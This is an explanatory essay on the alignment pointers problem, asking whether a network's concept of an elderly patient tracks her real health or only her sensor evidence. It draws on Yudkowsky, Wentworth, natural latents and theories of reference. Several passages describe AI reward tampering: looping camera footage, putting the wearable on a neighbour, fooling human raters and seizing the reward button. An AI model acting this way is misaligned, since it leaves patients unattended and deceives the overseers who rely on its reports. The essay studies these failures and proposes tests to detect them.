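# Whether a neural network's concept of a person refers to the person or to the evidence about them

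## The person, the evidence and the network's concept

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable internal settings, which a training procedure tunes until the program does well on examples. Networks trained on human text, images and ratings learn a great deal about people, but only through signals that people cause, such as typed text, camera pixels, wrist-sensor readings and raters' scores. The person and their condition are the distal object, meaning the thing in the world that causes the signals, and the signals are the proximal evidence.

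Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, disagree about whether a network's concept of a person refers to the person or to the evidence about them. Suppose a network has learned a concept that fits the label "this patient is well". The concept might track the patient or the patient's record. In ordinary use nobody would notice the difference. It shows once a system acts on the concept, because some ways of making a record look healthy don't make the patient healthy.

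Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, described an early version of the worry in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016). He gave the example of teaching a system to cure cancer by showing it healthy patients through a webcam. The system receives a pattern of pixels, and Yudkowsky asked how its goal could come to concern the real patients. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) set out the wider problem in *The Pointers Problem*, a name he borrowed from another writer's posts, and called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time.

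### Maria

Suppose a home-care system looks after Maria, an elderly woman who lives alone. Let W = 1 if she is well and W = 0 if she isn't. The system receives three signals that depend on W. A wearable records her pulse and movement, a camera films the living room, and Maria types messages. The system has no direct access to W itself. A program turns the signals into a score, R, and the developers train the system to get a high R.

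Another variable, T, represents sensor tampering. T is 1 when something has altered the signals, or what the sensors read, so that the signals look good whatever state Maria is in. Examples include playing a looped camera recording, strapping the wearable to a healthy neighbour, and coaxing Maria into typing that she feels fine. For simplicity, suppose that the signals are accurate when T = 0 and all indicate "well" when T = 1.

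A *person concept* is an internal representation that varies with Maria's real condition, even when the evidence about it is misleading. An *evidence concept* varies with what the evidence indicates, whatever her real condition is.

| Maria (W) | Tampering (T) | Signals | Score (R) | Person concept | Evidence concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| well | no | well | high | well | well |
| unwell | no | unwell | low | unwell | unwell |
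| well | yes | well | high | well | well |
| unwell | yes | well | high | **unwell** | **well** |

The two concepts differ in one row. If T never occurs in the training data, that row never turns up, and the concepts always give the same answer. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because untampered nights contain no information about which concept the network has learned, whether there are ten of them or a million.

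Rare tampering barely helps either. In an invented example, the developers collect 10,000 nights of data, Maria is unwell on 5% of them, and on one night in 10,000 the signals freeze on a healthy reading for reasons unrelated to her health. The expected number of nights that separate the two concepts is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.05, so about nineteen in twenty such data sets would contain none. If the label is R, it is "high" even on a separating night, which is the evidence concept's answer. Such a night favours the person concept only if the label comes from outside the signals, for instance from a nurse who checks on her.

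The network has only signals to go on, so its concepts can follow W only as far as it has information about W. If every signal looks healthy and nothing else in the input suggests trouble, no representation inside the network can register that Maria is on the floor. The two concepts give different answers when the network has some information about T, such as a log entry showing that the footage repeats, or its own plan. A system evaluating a plan to loop the footage can predict both that Maria will still be ill and that the score will be high, and a person concept applied to that plan gives "unwell".

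*Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, describes a toy problem with the same structure. The goal is an apricot on a plate, and hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, with E₁ standing for the apricot. In the first phase of training, a cap on the agent's actions keeps some of the other variables at zero, and while they stay at zero the reward equals E₁. Once the cap is removed, some non-zero settings of those variables yield reward more easily, with no apricot on the plate. The entry predicts that an agent under standard training would first learn to produce apricots and later learn the easier interventions: making a fake apricot that fools the human observer, controlling the reward button, changing the wiring between the button and the agent's input, and controlling the input channel itself. Nobody had tested this prediction when the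 entry appeared.

In Maria's house, W corresponds to E₁, and T corresponds to the variables that stay at zero. With a cap on actions, tampering can be missing from the training data simply because the system wasn't yet able to do it.

### How a network comes to have a concept

Developers usually train a network in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict large amounts of varied data, for example by guessing the next word in a passage. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the network's settings to make the correct word a little more probable. Nobody tells the network what illness is, but it will be better at continuing a story about a woman who hasn't eaten for three days if something inside it tracks her condition.

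Developers then refine the network. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from feedback, it produces an answer or an action, and either human raters or a program such as the one that computes R scores the result. The procedure strengthens whatever computations led to high scores. Developers increasingly look to this later phase for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report.

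Saying that a network "has a concept" can mean that a direction in its activity corresponds to a property. For an input x, each layer of the network produces a long list of D numbers, h(x), which is its activity. This list is a point in a space with D dimensions. A direction d in that space is a set of weights, and multiplying each number in h(x) by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, h(x)·d. The usual criterion, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) puts it, is that d corresponds to a property if h(x)·d rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property in x. The classic example comes from networks that assign a list of numbers to each word. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", so there is something like a gender direction.

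The evidence for such directions is good for some concepts but patchy overall. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases on both sides. Researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. But some networks represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. In two networks, researchers found a direction for frequently mentioned relations, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

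The most instructive case in the survey is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a network's activity, to tell white stones from black ones. These probes were only 62–75% accurate, but the same kind of probe reached 99% when trained to separate the current player's stones from the opponent's. The network had encoded the stones by player rather than by color. A search for "Maria is well" could fail for the same reason, if the network encodes that information in different terms. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only once someone has specified the network, the place in the network, the definition of the property and the test data.

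In Maria's case, the problem is how the property is defined. The criterion is whether a property is present *in x*, the input, and Lee and colleagues likewise use "feature" for a concept or relation in an input. A direction that rises with signs of good health in the input meets that criterion whether it tracks Maria's health or her wearable's readings. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2023, takes a language model's numerical summaries of written examples, compresses them to a few dimensions, and tests whether those dimensions are enough to classify the examples by human wellbeing. In the simplest version there is one dimension, and the classifier only has to determine which end is better. Because the examples are text, with no real patient whose condition could differ from what is written, the method can find a wellbeing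 direction without showing whether it is a person concept or an evidence concept.

### Having a concept, referring with it, using it

People arguing about this subject often conflate three questions: whether the network has a concept of a person, what that concept refers to, and whether that concept is the one used in the network's goals or reports.

The answers can differ. A home-care network might have no representation of Maria's condition beyond a running summary of the sensor readings. Or it might have one that follows W quite well in every case tried so far, but could still stand for Maria's health, her heart's health, the health of old women in general, or what a careful nurse would conclude. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) describes a concept as binding to reality when there is a reliable and consistent mapping between the two and the concept gives its owner real predictive power.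 It also distinguishes categories, such as dogs in general, from individuals, such as one particular dog. Maria is an individual, and although pretraining supplies plenty of information about patients, it most likely supplies none about her.

Finally, a network might have an excellent concept of Maria's condition but never use it when choosing what to do. Its concept of the evidence could drive its actions, while its concept of the person is used only for predictions, such as when the nurse will call. A network asked how Maria is could also answer either from its own model of what is happening (a direct translator) or with the answer a human would reach from the visible evidence (a human simulator).

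Wentworth's estimates show how much this separation matters. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values, which are a harder target than one woman's health. Given such a representation, he put the chance that training on feedback produces a system aligned by way of it at only 10–20%. Together these imply a 7–14% chance of success, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He was thus much more optimistic about what networks represent than about what they would do with it. Finding W inside the home-care system with a probe would be evidence about the first step but not the second.

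### What people care about, and how they point to it

*The Pointers Problem* raises doubts about treating "Maria is well", as we have so far, as a plain fact that a network might or might not represent. Wentworth models a human as an idealised agent with its own model of the world, made up of variables joined by cause and effect. The agent observes very few of these variables directly and infers the rest, which are hidden, or *latent*, and include trees, cars and other people's moods. It chooses the action a that maximises E[u(X) | a], the expected value of a utility function u over the variables X of its own model. Most of the variables that u depends on are latent.

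Maria's daughter cares about W, and camera footage interests her only as a way of finding out about it. She wants her mother to be well, not just to believe that she is, so if the system fools her, she gains nothing she wanted. Wentworth gives a grimmer example in which an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. People give lower ranks to worlds whose pictures include mass graves, mostly seen in news reports, and fail to notice the killing in the others. The AI infers that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It has learned to improve people's estimates of how good a world is, which is easier than improving the world.

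Yet the daughter's "well" is also a variable in her own model, and nothing guarantees that the world contains a matching item. Somebody may sincerely care whether ghosts are actually happy, though no state of the world will settle the matter. In a subtler case, Maria's daughter may want her "to be herself again" after a stroke, but a system that models Maria as a body with vital signs may have no corresponding variable. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do, and what "correspond" would mean. A system that adopts the human's model also adopts its mistakes, but if the system relies on its own model, that model may not define the thing the human values. Wentworth doesn't think every case is hopeless. "Tree", for example, picks out a pattern that even an alien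 could recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict others.

Watching what people choose does not solve the problem. The daughter acts on her estimate of W, so her choices cannot show how she would value the cases at issue, in which that estimate is wrong.

Even if W is a good variable in everyone's model, someone still has to indicate it to the network, and the older worry is about how to do that. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines teaching a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of a webcam, and another watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The causal chain runs from the farm to the strawberry, to the pedestal, to what the second person sees, to her judgement, to her hand on the button. The teachers mean the strawberry, but the training signal is the button.

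One day she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. A theory of what makes the button go down explains that label, but a theory of strawberries doesn't. In general, a concept from further along the chain can fit the labels better than one nearer the strawberry, because it accounts for both the strawberry's influence and the errors. Yudkowsky concludes that for a system able to model the whole chain, the best-fitting concept will always be "whatever gets the button pressed". A convincing plastic strawberry satisfies that concept, as does a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Letting the system test its hypothesis by experiment makes the problem worse, because pressing the button directly does produce a positive label.

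Banana peels are rare, but some errors are regular. If a nurse rates Maria's nights from camera footage and marks every motionless patient as peacefully asleep, a network can learn that error.

### Two positions

Some people think training may well get this right by default, because pretraining comes before feedback. Pretraining data about sick people include text, pictures and conversations from countless sources with little in common except the people, so the most efficient way to predict them all is to represent the people. Wentworth adds that "human" is probably a natural abstraction, a summary that many different learners would arrive at. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, provides some evidence on timing that fits this view. It reports that concepts related to trustworthiness become readable along a direction early in pretraining. So by the time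 feedback starts, something like W is already there and easy to use, while a detailed model of the sensors, the scoring program and the nurse's habits may still take a lot of learning. If the feedback is good enough to pick out W but too noisy to reveal how it is produced, the network can score well by relying on W and may never find the better-fitting alternative. It would then use a true model of Maria's condition as a stand-in for the score. Others on this side object to the idea that a network must end up aiming at its reward. Reward reshapes a network's computations during training, and they think showing that the result will care about sensor readings takes as much argument as showing that it will care about Maria.

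The strongest version of the opposing position can accept nearly all of that account of knowledge. Yudkowsky sets it out in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. When a network's model of Maria is wrong, its predictions fail and training corrects it. When its model is right but its goal is the score, no prediction fails, and nothing corrects the goal as long as aiming at the score and aiming at Maria produce the same behaviour. The score cannot serve as ground truth, because a system can also get a high score by deceiving or replacing the people behind it. Raters make systematic mistakes, so the best predictor of ratings includes those mistakes, and a system that maximises the predicted rating will seek out situations that cause them. Yudkowsky allows that a system's goals might come to point at things in the environment by accident, as human goals partly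 do. But he claims that nobody knows how to make this happen deliberately with loss functions, sensory inputs and rewards, and that a sufficiently powerful system aimed at anything shallower is lethal. He argues, for example, that nobody knows a function of webcam footage that would be satisfied only in worlds that are safe for the people outside the frame.

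## Deciding what would count as referring to a real person

Both sides of this dispute describe concepts as being "about" Maria, so anyone judging a particular system has to decide what that requires. The philosopher Papineau's *Teleosemantics* starts from truth conditions, which divide the possible situations into those that make a representation true and those that don't. On a night when Maria is ill and the footage is a loop, the network's state is false if it means "Maria is well" and true if it means "the signals look good". A theory of reference has to identify a fact about the network, its past or its surroundings that gives the state one meaning rather than the other.

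### Where the word came from

Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, though it was Gödel who proved this. Luke texts the claim to a friend, and some ants at a picnic trace the same sentence in the sand by chance. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model, a network that produces text, is more like Luke or the ants. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano. Luke's beliefs can't be what connects the name to Peano, because his only substantive belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel.

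According to Saul Kripke and other philosophers since the 1970s, a word's history connects it to what it refers to. Somebody names a thing, other people learn the name from earlier users, and later uses refer to the thing first named. Hilary Putnam made a similar point with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, speakers on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water". The word still referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because the speakers were using it for different liquids. Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means beeches by "beech", since he uses the word for whatever tree the experts apply it to.

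Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings of symbols a language model receives have histories, and that those histories may fix what the symbols refer to whether or not the model has any access to them. This answers a common objection, that models receive only strings of symbols and nothing in the arrangement of symbols fixes what they stand for. On this view, if Maria's daughter typed Maria's name into the system's instructions, the name refers to Maria when the system writes "Maria's pulse is 72". If someone has strapped the wearable to the healthy neighbour, the sentence is a mistake about Maria rather than a correct statement about the neighbour.

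Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose uses of a word trace back to its referent. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Membership may require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "elm" to "tree", but language models are good at linking words. It may also require intentions, though Luke's case shows that these can't be intentions to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. An implicit intention to use a word as other people use it is a weaker requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models meet it, but warn against asking more of a model than of a child. They report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), also argue that machines can refer because of their connections to the outside world, but consider the standard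 causal theories too biased towards humans to apply.

Even a very simple system can refer in this way. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), consider n-gram models, which pick each word according to what followed the previous n − 1 words in their source texts. When n is very large, such a model copies its sources, and its "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare through the text it copied. By the same reasoning, a lookup table built from the daughter's letters could refer to Maria.

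### What the state responds to, and what it is for

Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed another family of theories, based on information and function. Every effect carries information about its causes, as smoke does about fire. But a state that simply meant whatever caused it could never be wrong, so these philosophers add function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood. Likewise, a state has the function of tracking something if evolution or learning preserved it because it tracked that thing, and it misrepresents when it fails to track it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) state the combined theory as requiring that a representation carry information about something, have the function of doing so, and be used for that reason.

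On Neander's theory, a state is about C if some mechanism has the function of producing that state in response to C. Worms reliably activate cells called T5(2) in a toad's midbrain, and we would like to say that this activity is about worms. But Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the mechanism also has the function of producing the activity in response to worm-shaped images on the retina. Toads that responded to worms did better than toads that didn't, but they responded to worms by responding to these images. So why is the activity about the worm and not the image? Philosophers call this the distality problem.

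Maria's condition likewise affects her pulse, which affects the wearable's reading. That reading is stored as a number in a file and then becomes part of the network's input. As long as nobody tampers with this chain, training that rewards a state for tracking her condition also rewards it for tracking every later link. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories relying on information alone place content at the wrong point in the causal chain. The toad example shows that adding a function doesn't automatically fix this.

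Neander's solution is that if one candidate for the content carries information about another, but not the reverse, the second is the content. A retinal image carries information about the worm and not vice versa, so the content is the worm. By the same rule, the content is Maria rather than the wearable.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argued that Neander's theory still fails, using a counterexample that Garson recounts. Suppose some insects turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads have evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. Red carries information about potassium, so under the rule the toad's state can be about potassium, although Neander wanted perception to represent surface properties. The rule is also hard to apply to data. Mutual information, the usual statistical measure, is the same in both directions, so one can't tell from a record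 of untampered nights which way the information runs without already knowing the causal order.

Millikan held that what a state represents depends on what uses it and on what must be true for that use to succeed. A toad benefits from snapping only if there is food there, so on this account its state represents food rather than the retinal image. The same reasoning would favor Maria over the signals if the network's success depended on her health alone. But success in training was a high score, and on untampered nights her health and the healthy-looking signals both help explain the score.

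Dretske conceded that the problem has no principled solution for a creature with only one way of detecting a thing, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet. But suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and each triggers the same internal state. The snake is then the obvious candidate for what the state is about, since either the image or the sound can trigger it without the other. A critic could still say that the state is about "this image or that sound". Dretske answered that the rat can learn new signs of the snake, such as a smell, so no fixed list of stimuli gives the state's content over time.

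But at any moment the list is finite. Perhaps the state has one content that changes as the rat learns and another that stays the same, and Dretske has merely stipulated that only the constant one counts. Garson replies that the function of the rat's mechanism is to respond to whatever stimuli learning recruits, and was never to respond to a particular list.

Schulte relies instead on perceptual constancy. A tennis ball seems to stay about the same size as it approaches, even though its image on the retina grows. Since very different images produce the same perceptual state, no single image is a good candidate for the state's content. Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural (least disjunctive) of the state's normal causes, which excludes long lists of images. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them, so the toad's state is about red rather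 than potassium.

Garson objects that the constancy condition is a narrower case of Dretske's many routes, and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it. He also considers the naturalness condition ad hoc. He thinks the potassium example belongs to a different problem, because being red and being rich in potassium are two properties of the same insect. The corresponding puzzle in Maria's house is whether a state represents that her heart is fine or that she is well. Schulte (2022) defended his proposal against Garson in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, and the wider dispute remains open. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, theories of this kind still lack a satisfactory answer to some of the most important objections to them, above all the indeterminacy of content.

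Dretske's appeal to learning and Schulte's appeal to constancy rule out crude proximal contents, such as a particular pattern of pixels, but they don't rule out the evidence concept, "what the signals indicate", which matters most for tampering. In Maria's house, the wearable, the camera and her messages all feed one internal state, and the developers could add a pressure mat under her mattress. It isn't plausible that such a state is about a pattern of pixels. But it could still be about what the signals indicate, because that also stays constant across camera angles and includes the mat's signals once the network learns to read them.

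A defender can answer that these signals have little in common except that Maria's good health normally produces them, so her health explains why they belong together. That seems a good answer if the labels came from careful checks on Maria herself, but it's weaker if they came from a nurse watching the footage, because what the nurse would conclude explains the grouping just as well.

### From toads to language models

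Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the traditional worries about determinate content as misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. They ask whether anything inside a language model refers to the world at all, independently of how users interpret it. They distinguish such reference from other things people call "grounding", such as links between words and images or between words and other words.

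They think the information condition is easy to meet. People who write about the world leave traces of it in their text, so a model that learns from the text is indirectly causally connected to the things described. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on a similar chain of testimony. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise holds that if reference arises at all, it will be because human practice has left relational traces in language and training turns them into stable numerical relations.

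The function condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards correct guesses about the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière look first to the later phase of training, where, in their example, human judges give feedback by choosing the more truthful of two answers. This training preserves internal states because they help produce true answers, which gives those states the function of tracking the facts. The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model impressive needn't be what gives its states meaning.

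A more serious difficulty here is that the distality problem arises again with the raters, because the procedure rewards what they believe to be true, even when they are mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a convincing reason to think that this training connects the model to something outside the text, but in Maria's case we would need to know whether it connects the model to her or to the raters.

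They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes create functions of this kind, because representing a situation is an efficient way to predict many descriptions of it. Their main evidence is the network trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed its internal record of a piece from the opponent's to the player's own, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, so the network evidently uses the record. But the moves in an Othello game completely determine the board. The evidence and the object therefore can't disagree, and we can't learn from this case which one a network would follow if they did. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to create such functions only in limited domains.

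Training a network on images as well as text doesn't settle the question either. They discuss CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and doubt that it refers to the world in their sense, because nothing in its training clearly rewards more than successful matching.

Some evidence suggests that text and images lead to similar representations. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared fourteen vision models with fourteen language models. They fitted a simple mapping between the two sets of representations and tested it on concepts they had held back. In the best cases, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates about 64% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the baselines. They infer that both kinds of model are modelling the world, because the world is the only source their training data share.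 Their reasoning resembles Dretske's argument about the rat, with text and pictures as the two routes.

We can learn less about Maria from it than we might hope, because pictures are evidence too, and the shared concepts are of kinds of things rather than of individuals. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that networks represent their targets in some overall sense, but sees no general reason to believe that their internal parts correspond to individual parts of the target.

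### Changing the person and the evidence separately

For judging an actual system, the most useful part of this literature is the method behind the examples, which is to break the chain somewhere and see what the network's internal state varies with. A *dissociation test* does this deliberately. The testers change the evidence while keeping Maria's condition fixed, then do the reverse. Each time, they look at the network's internal state, its report and its choice of action. "Evidence" here means the signals that feed the score. The system also needs some other trace of her condition, such as a message from a neighbour who has just seen her.

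Here is an invented set of results, with 100 simulated nights in each condition and such a message always available.

| | Maria well, signals good | Maria unwell, signals good | Maria well, signals bad | Maria unwell, signals bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state indicates "well" | 98 | 12 | 90 | 3 |
| Report is "well" | 99 | 91 | 15 | 4 |
| System doesn't call the nurse | 99 | 95 | 10 | 2 |

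On nights with good signals, whether Maria is well changes the internal state on 98 − 12 = 86 nights per hundred, but changes the report on only 8 and the decision about the nurse on only 4. On nights when she is unwell, changing the signals changes the internal state on 9 nights per hundred, the report on 87 and the decision on 93. This network represents Maria's condition quite well, but its reports and decisions follow the signals. Someone who examined only its internal state would therefore have far too much confidence in what it reports and decides.

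Whether a system calls a nurse is an imperfect test of what guides its actions, because a system guided by Maria's condition might call whenever any signal looks bad, to be safe. Choices between plans are a better test. Suppose Maria is ill, and calling the nurse and looping the footage would both lead to good signals. A system guided only by the signals has no reason to prefer calling the nurse, and looping the footage may take less effort. Or suppose Maria will be equally well under two plans, but one involves asking her to wave at the camera every hour so that the footage scores better. A system guided by her condition has no reason to choose that plan unless the better footage would help somebody look after her.

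The test can't tell a person concept from an evidence concept when a change in Maria leaves no trace in any input, because both then give "well". Her daughter would make the same mistake if she were watching looped footage, but nobody would conclude that she had been thinking about the footage all along. Similarly, before anyone knew chemistry, a prankster could have replaced the water in a glass with XYZ, the lookalike from the Twin Earth thought experiment, without the drinker noticing. The drinker's word "water" would still have referred to H₂O. A dissociation test measures what a system can distinguish and what it does with the distinction, so failing one doesn't prove that a word lacks its usual reference.

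A system can also pass the test without referring to Maria. The neighbour's message is itself evidence, so a system that heeds it may be following "what all my inputs indicate". While the system is only interpreting inputs it already has, following them is very hard to distinguish from carefully estimating Maria's condition. As with the plan to loop the footage, the difference appears when the system considers altering the message too. Experiments inside networks and benchmarks with altered sensors carry out parts of this test, but a thorough version must include plans that would corrupt all the evidence the system will later receive.

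### Why reference alone doesn't settle the safety question

A dishonest nurse who writes in Maria's chart that she is well, knowing that she isn't, still refers to Maria. She has to know whose chart she is falsifying. A home-care system that plans to loop Maria's footage also refers to her. Its word "Maria" comes from her daughter's use of the name, so by Kripke's and Putnam's standards it refers to the woman on the floor. But that history doesn't make a system that selects plans by their predicted score any less likely to choose this plan.

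Theories based on function come closer to an answer because they depend on what a state does in the system. But a state can have the function of tracking Maria's condition, and track it well, without guiding the system's choices.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a thought experiment that separates reference from behaviour even more clearly. One model is trained normally. Another, which they call Swamp LLM, gets exactly the same internal settings by chance when it is randomly initialised. On their theory, the trained model's states refer to things in the world, but the duplicate's don't because it has no history of learning. Yet the two perform the same computations. If each were put in charge of Maria, with the same inputs and the same random draws, both would call the nurse or both would loop the footage. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related challenge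 to their account by asking whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding.

A defender of the causal view can fairly reply that the theory is meant to explain what would make a statement true, not to predict conduct. If the system's "Maria is well" were about the signals, it would be correct on the night of the looped footage, and her daughter would have no grounds for calling it false. On the causal view, the statement is about Maria and is false. The daughter can therefore judge the system by whether its statements are true of her mother, although the theory doesn't ensure that they will be.

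Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish what a word refers to from what the speaker using it refers to. The defender can therefore require not only that the word "Maria" have the right history, but also that the system itself intend to use it as others do. This may be a better account of speaking, but it doesn't exclude tampering, because the dishonest nurse also intends to use the name as others do.

A more promising reply applies to goals that developers state in words. If they instruct the system to keep Maria well, and it acts on what the instruction means, then its goal refers to whatever the words refer to. Putnam's idea of deference could even help, because a system that takes "well" to mean whatever Maria and her doctors mean by it has a reason to treat its own health score as fallible. Such a system can defer to a doctor about what "well" means and still have to find out whether Maria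 is well. But if its goal is to obtain the doctor's verdict that she is well, it can succeed by fooling the doctor. Either way, the reply assumes that training has made the system act on what the instruction means, which the history of Maria's name can't do.

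## Why predicting varied data might produce concepts of real people

A system can act on an instruction about Maria's health only if something inside it tracks her health. Developers don't build that in by hand, so it has to come from training. The main argument that training will produce it is the natural abstraction argument, which Wentworth set out in *Alignment By Default*.

### What survives at a distance

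A simulation of every molecule in Maria's house would predict everything the sensors are going to record, including the night she falls, but no single variable in it would mean "Maria is well". Someone would still have to work out which arrangements of molecules amount to a healthy woman. So predictive power alone doesn't produce a usable concept. But real networks of quite different designs, trained on different data, do have simple representations of things like trees, sometimes in a single neuron, and something besides prediction must explain why.

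Wentworth's explanation combines noise with limited capacity. The exact position of a molecule in a tree has effects nearby, but the jostling of the air wipes them out before they reach an observer. The position of one of Maria's blood cells at nine in the evening similarly has no detectable effect on what her daughter hears on the phone the next day. Pneumonia does affect what the daughter hears, along with the pharmacy's orders, the doctor's diary and the neighbour's plans. A short summary of Maria therefore contains nearly all the information about her that helps predict distant things, and it is much the same whichever of them one wants to predict. A network can't pass the state of every molecule from one layer to the next, so if it has to predict distant things, it does better by keeping the summary.

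A machine with unlimited memory would not need summaries, though Wentworth doesn't expect real systems to come close to that soon. The argument also depends on what data the system receives. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, and a network that has only received readings from one wearable may be able to predict them with a summary of the wearable, without a concept of the person wearing it.

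A more awkward limit is that the summary contains only what affects distant things, and Maria's daughter also cares about some things that have no such effect. A tumour without symptoms leaves almost no trace outside Maria's body, so representing it would barely improve predictions, but her daughter wouldn't call her well.

Wentworth has given several probabilities for these ideas, and they are easy to mix up. His 70% from 2020 was for a simple internal representation of human values. He was surer about "human" itself, and treated values as a property of humans, much as branching patterns are a property of trees. He later explained that the 70% covered both the general hypothesis and the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. In 2024 he put the chance that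 natural abstraction basically fails at 10–20%. His 10–20% from 2020 was for a different claim, about training on feedback. None of these probabilities is about whether a network's concept of one woman refers to her or to her records.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of the argument into theorems. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, as long as it accounts for all the connections between the observations.

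Two conditions together give Alice her guarantee. The first is *mediation*, which means that the observations are independent of each other once the value of the latent Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂, X₃ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ) · P(X₃ | Λ)

For example, each roll of a loaded die gives information about the next, but only because it is evidence about the die's bias, so the rolls are independent for someone who already knows the bias.

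The second condition is *redundancy*, meaning each observation alone is enough to determine the latent. In the approximate version, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every observation Xᵢ, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once Xᵢ is known, in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit), and ε is a small error. For example, the color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, because you can tell the color from any one of them. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser version in their examples, in which the latent can be recovered after leaving out any one observation, as the bias of a die can from 999 of 1,000 rolls.

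A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because we can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk barely help us predict the details of another.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each reveal Λ′, and all the information they share passes through Λ. Their shared information includes Λ′, so Λ must contain Λ′ too. A natural latent is therefore a function of every other mediator, including whatever Bob uses. Conversely, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whichever mediator Bob uses only if it can be read from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, because Bob could use either one as his latent.

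The results still hold when the conditions are only approximately met, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median, and then does the same with a second batch of flips. She usually gets the same median, so the median is nearly redundant across the two batches, with an error of about 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines her median to within about 0.12 bits.

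The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information, but not that anybody could extract it. Bob might be simulating every molecule, in which case getting the temperature would take an enormous calculation. Showing that a network would represent the information as a simple direction in its activity still requires the argument about capacity. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that carry the shared information, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. For some sets of observations, no natural latent exists.

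### Three signals and a hospital record

This invented example applies the two conditions to Maria. Suppose she is well on half of all nights, and the wearable, the camera and her messages each match her real condition, W, 95% of the time, with independent errors. Each signal is then 19 times as likely to read "well" when she is well as when she isn't. If two signals agree, the odds that they are right are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1. If all three agree, the odds are 6,859 to 1.

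W meets the mediation condition exactly, because the errors are independent, but it meets the redundancy condition only roughly. One reading leaves 0.29 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, two leave 0.12 bits on average, and three leave 0.04. Grouping the readings helps, as Wentworth and Lorell point out for dice. With two groups of three readings each, the theorem guarantees that any variable connecting the groups determines W to within 0.09 bits. With two single readings, the guarantee is only to within 0.57 bits, which is too loose to be much use.

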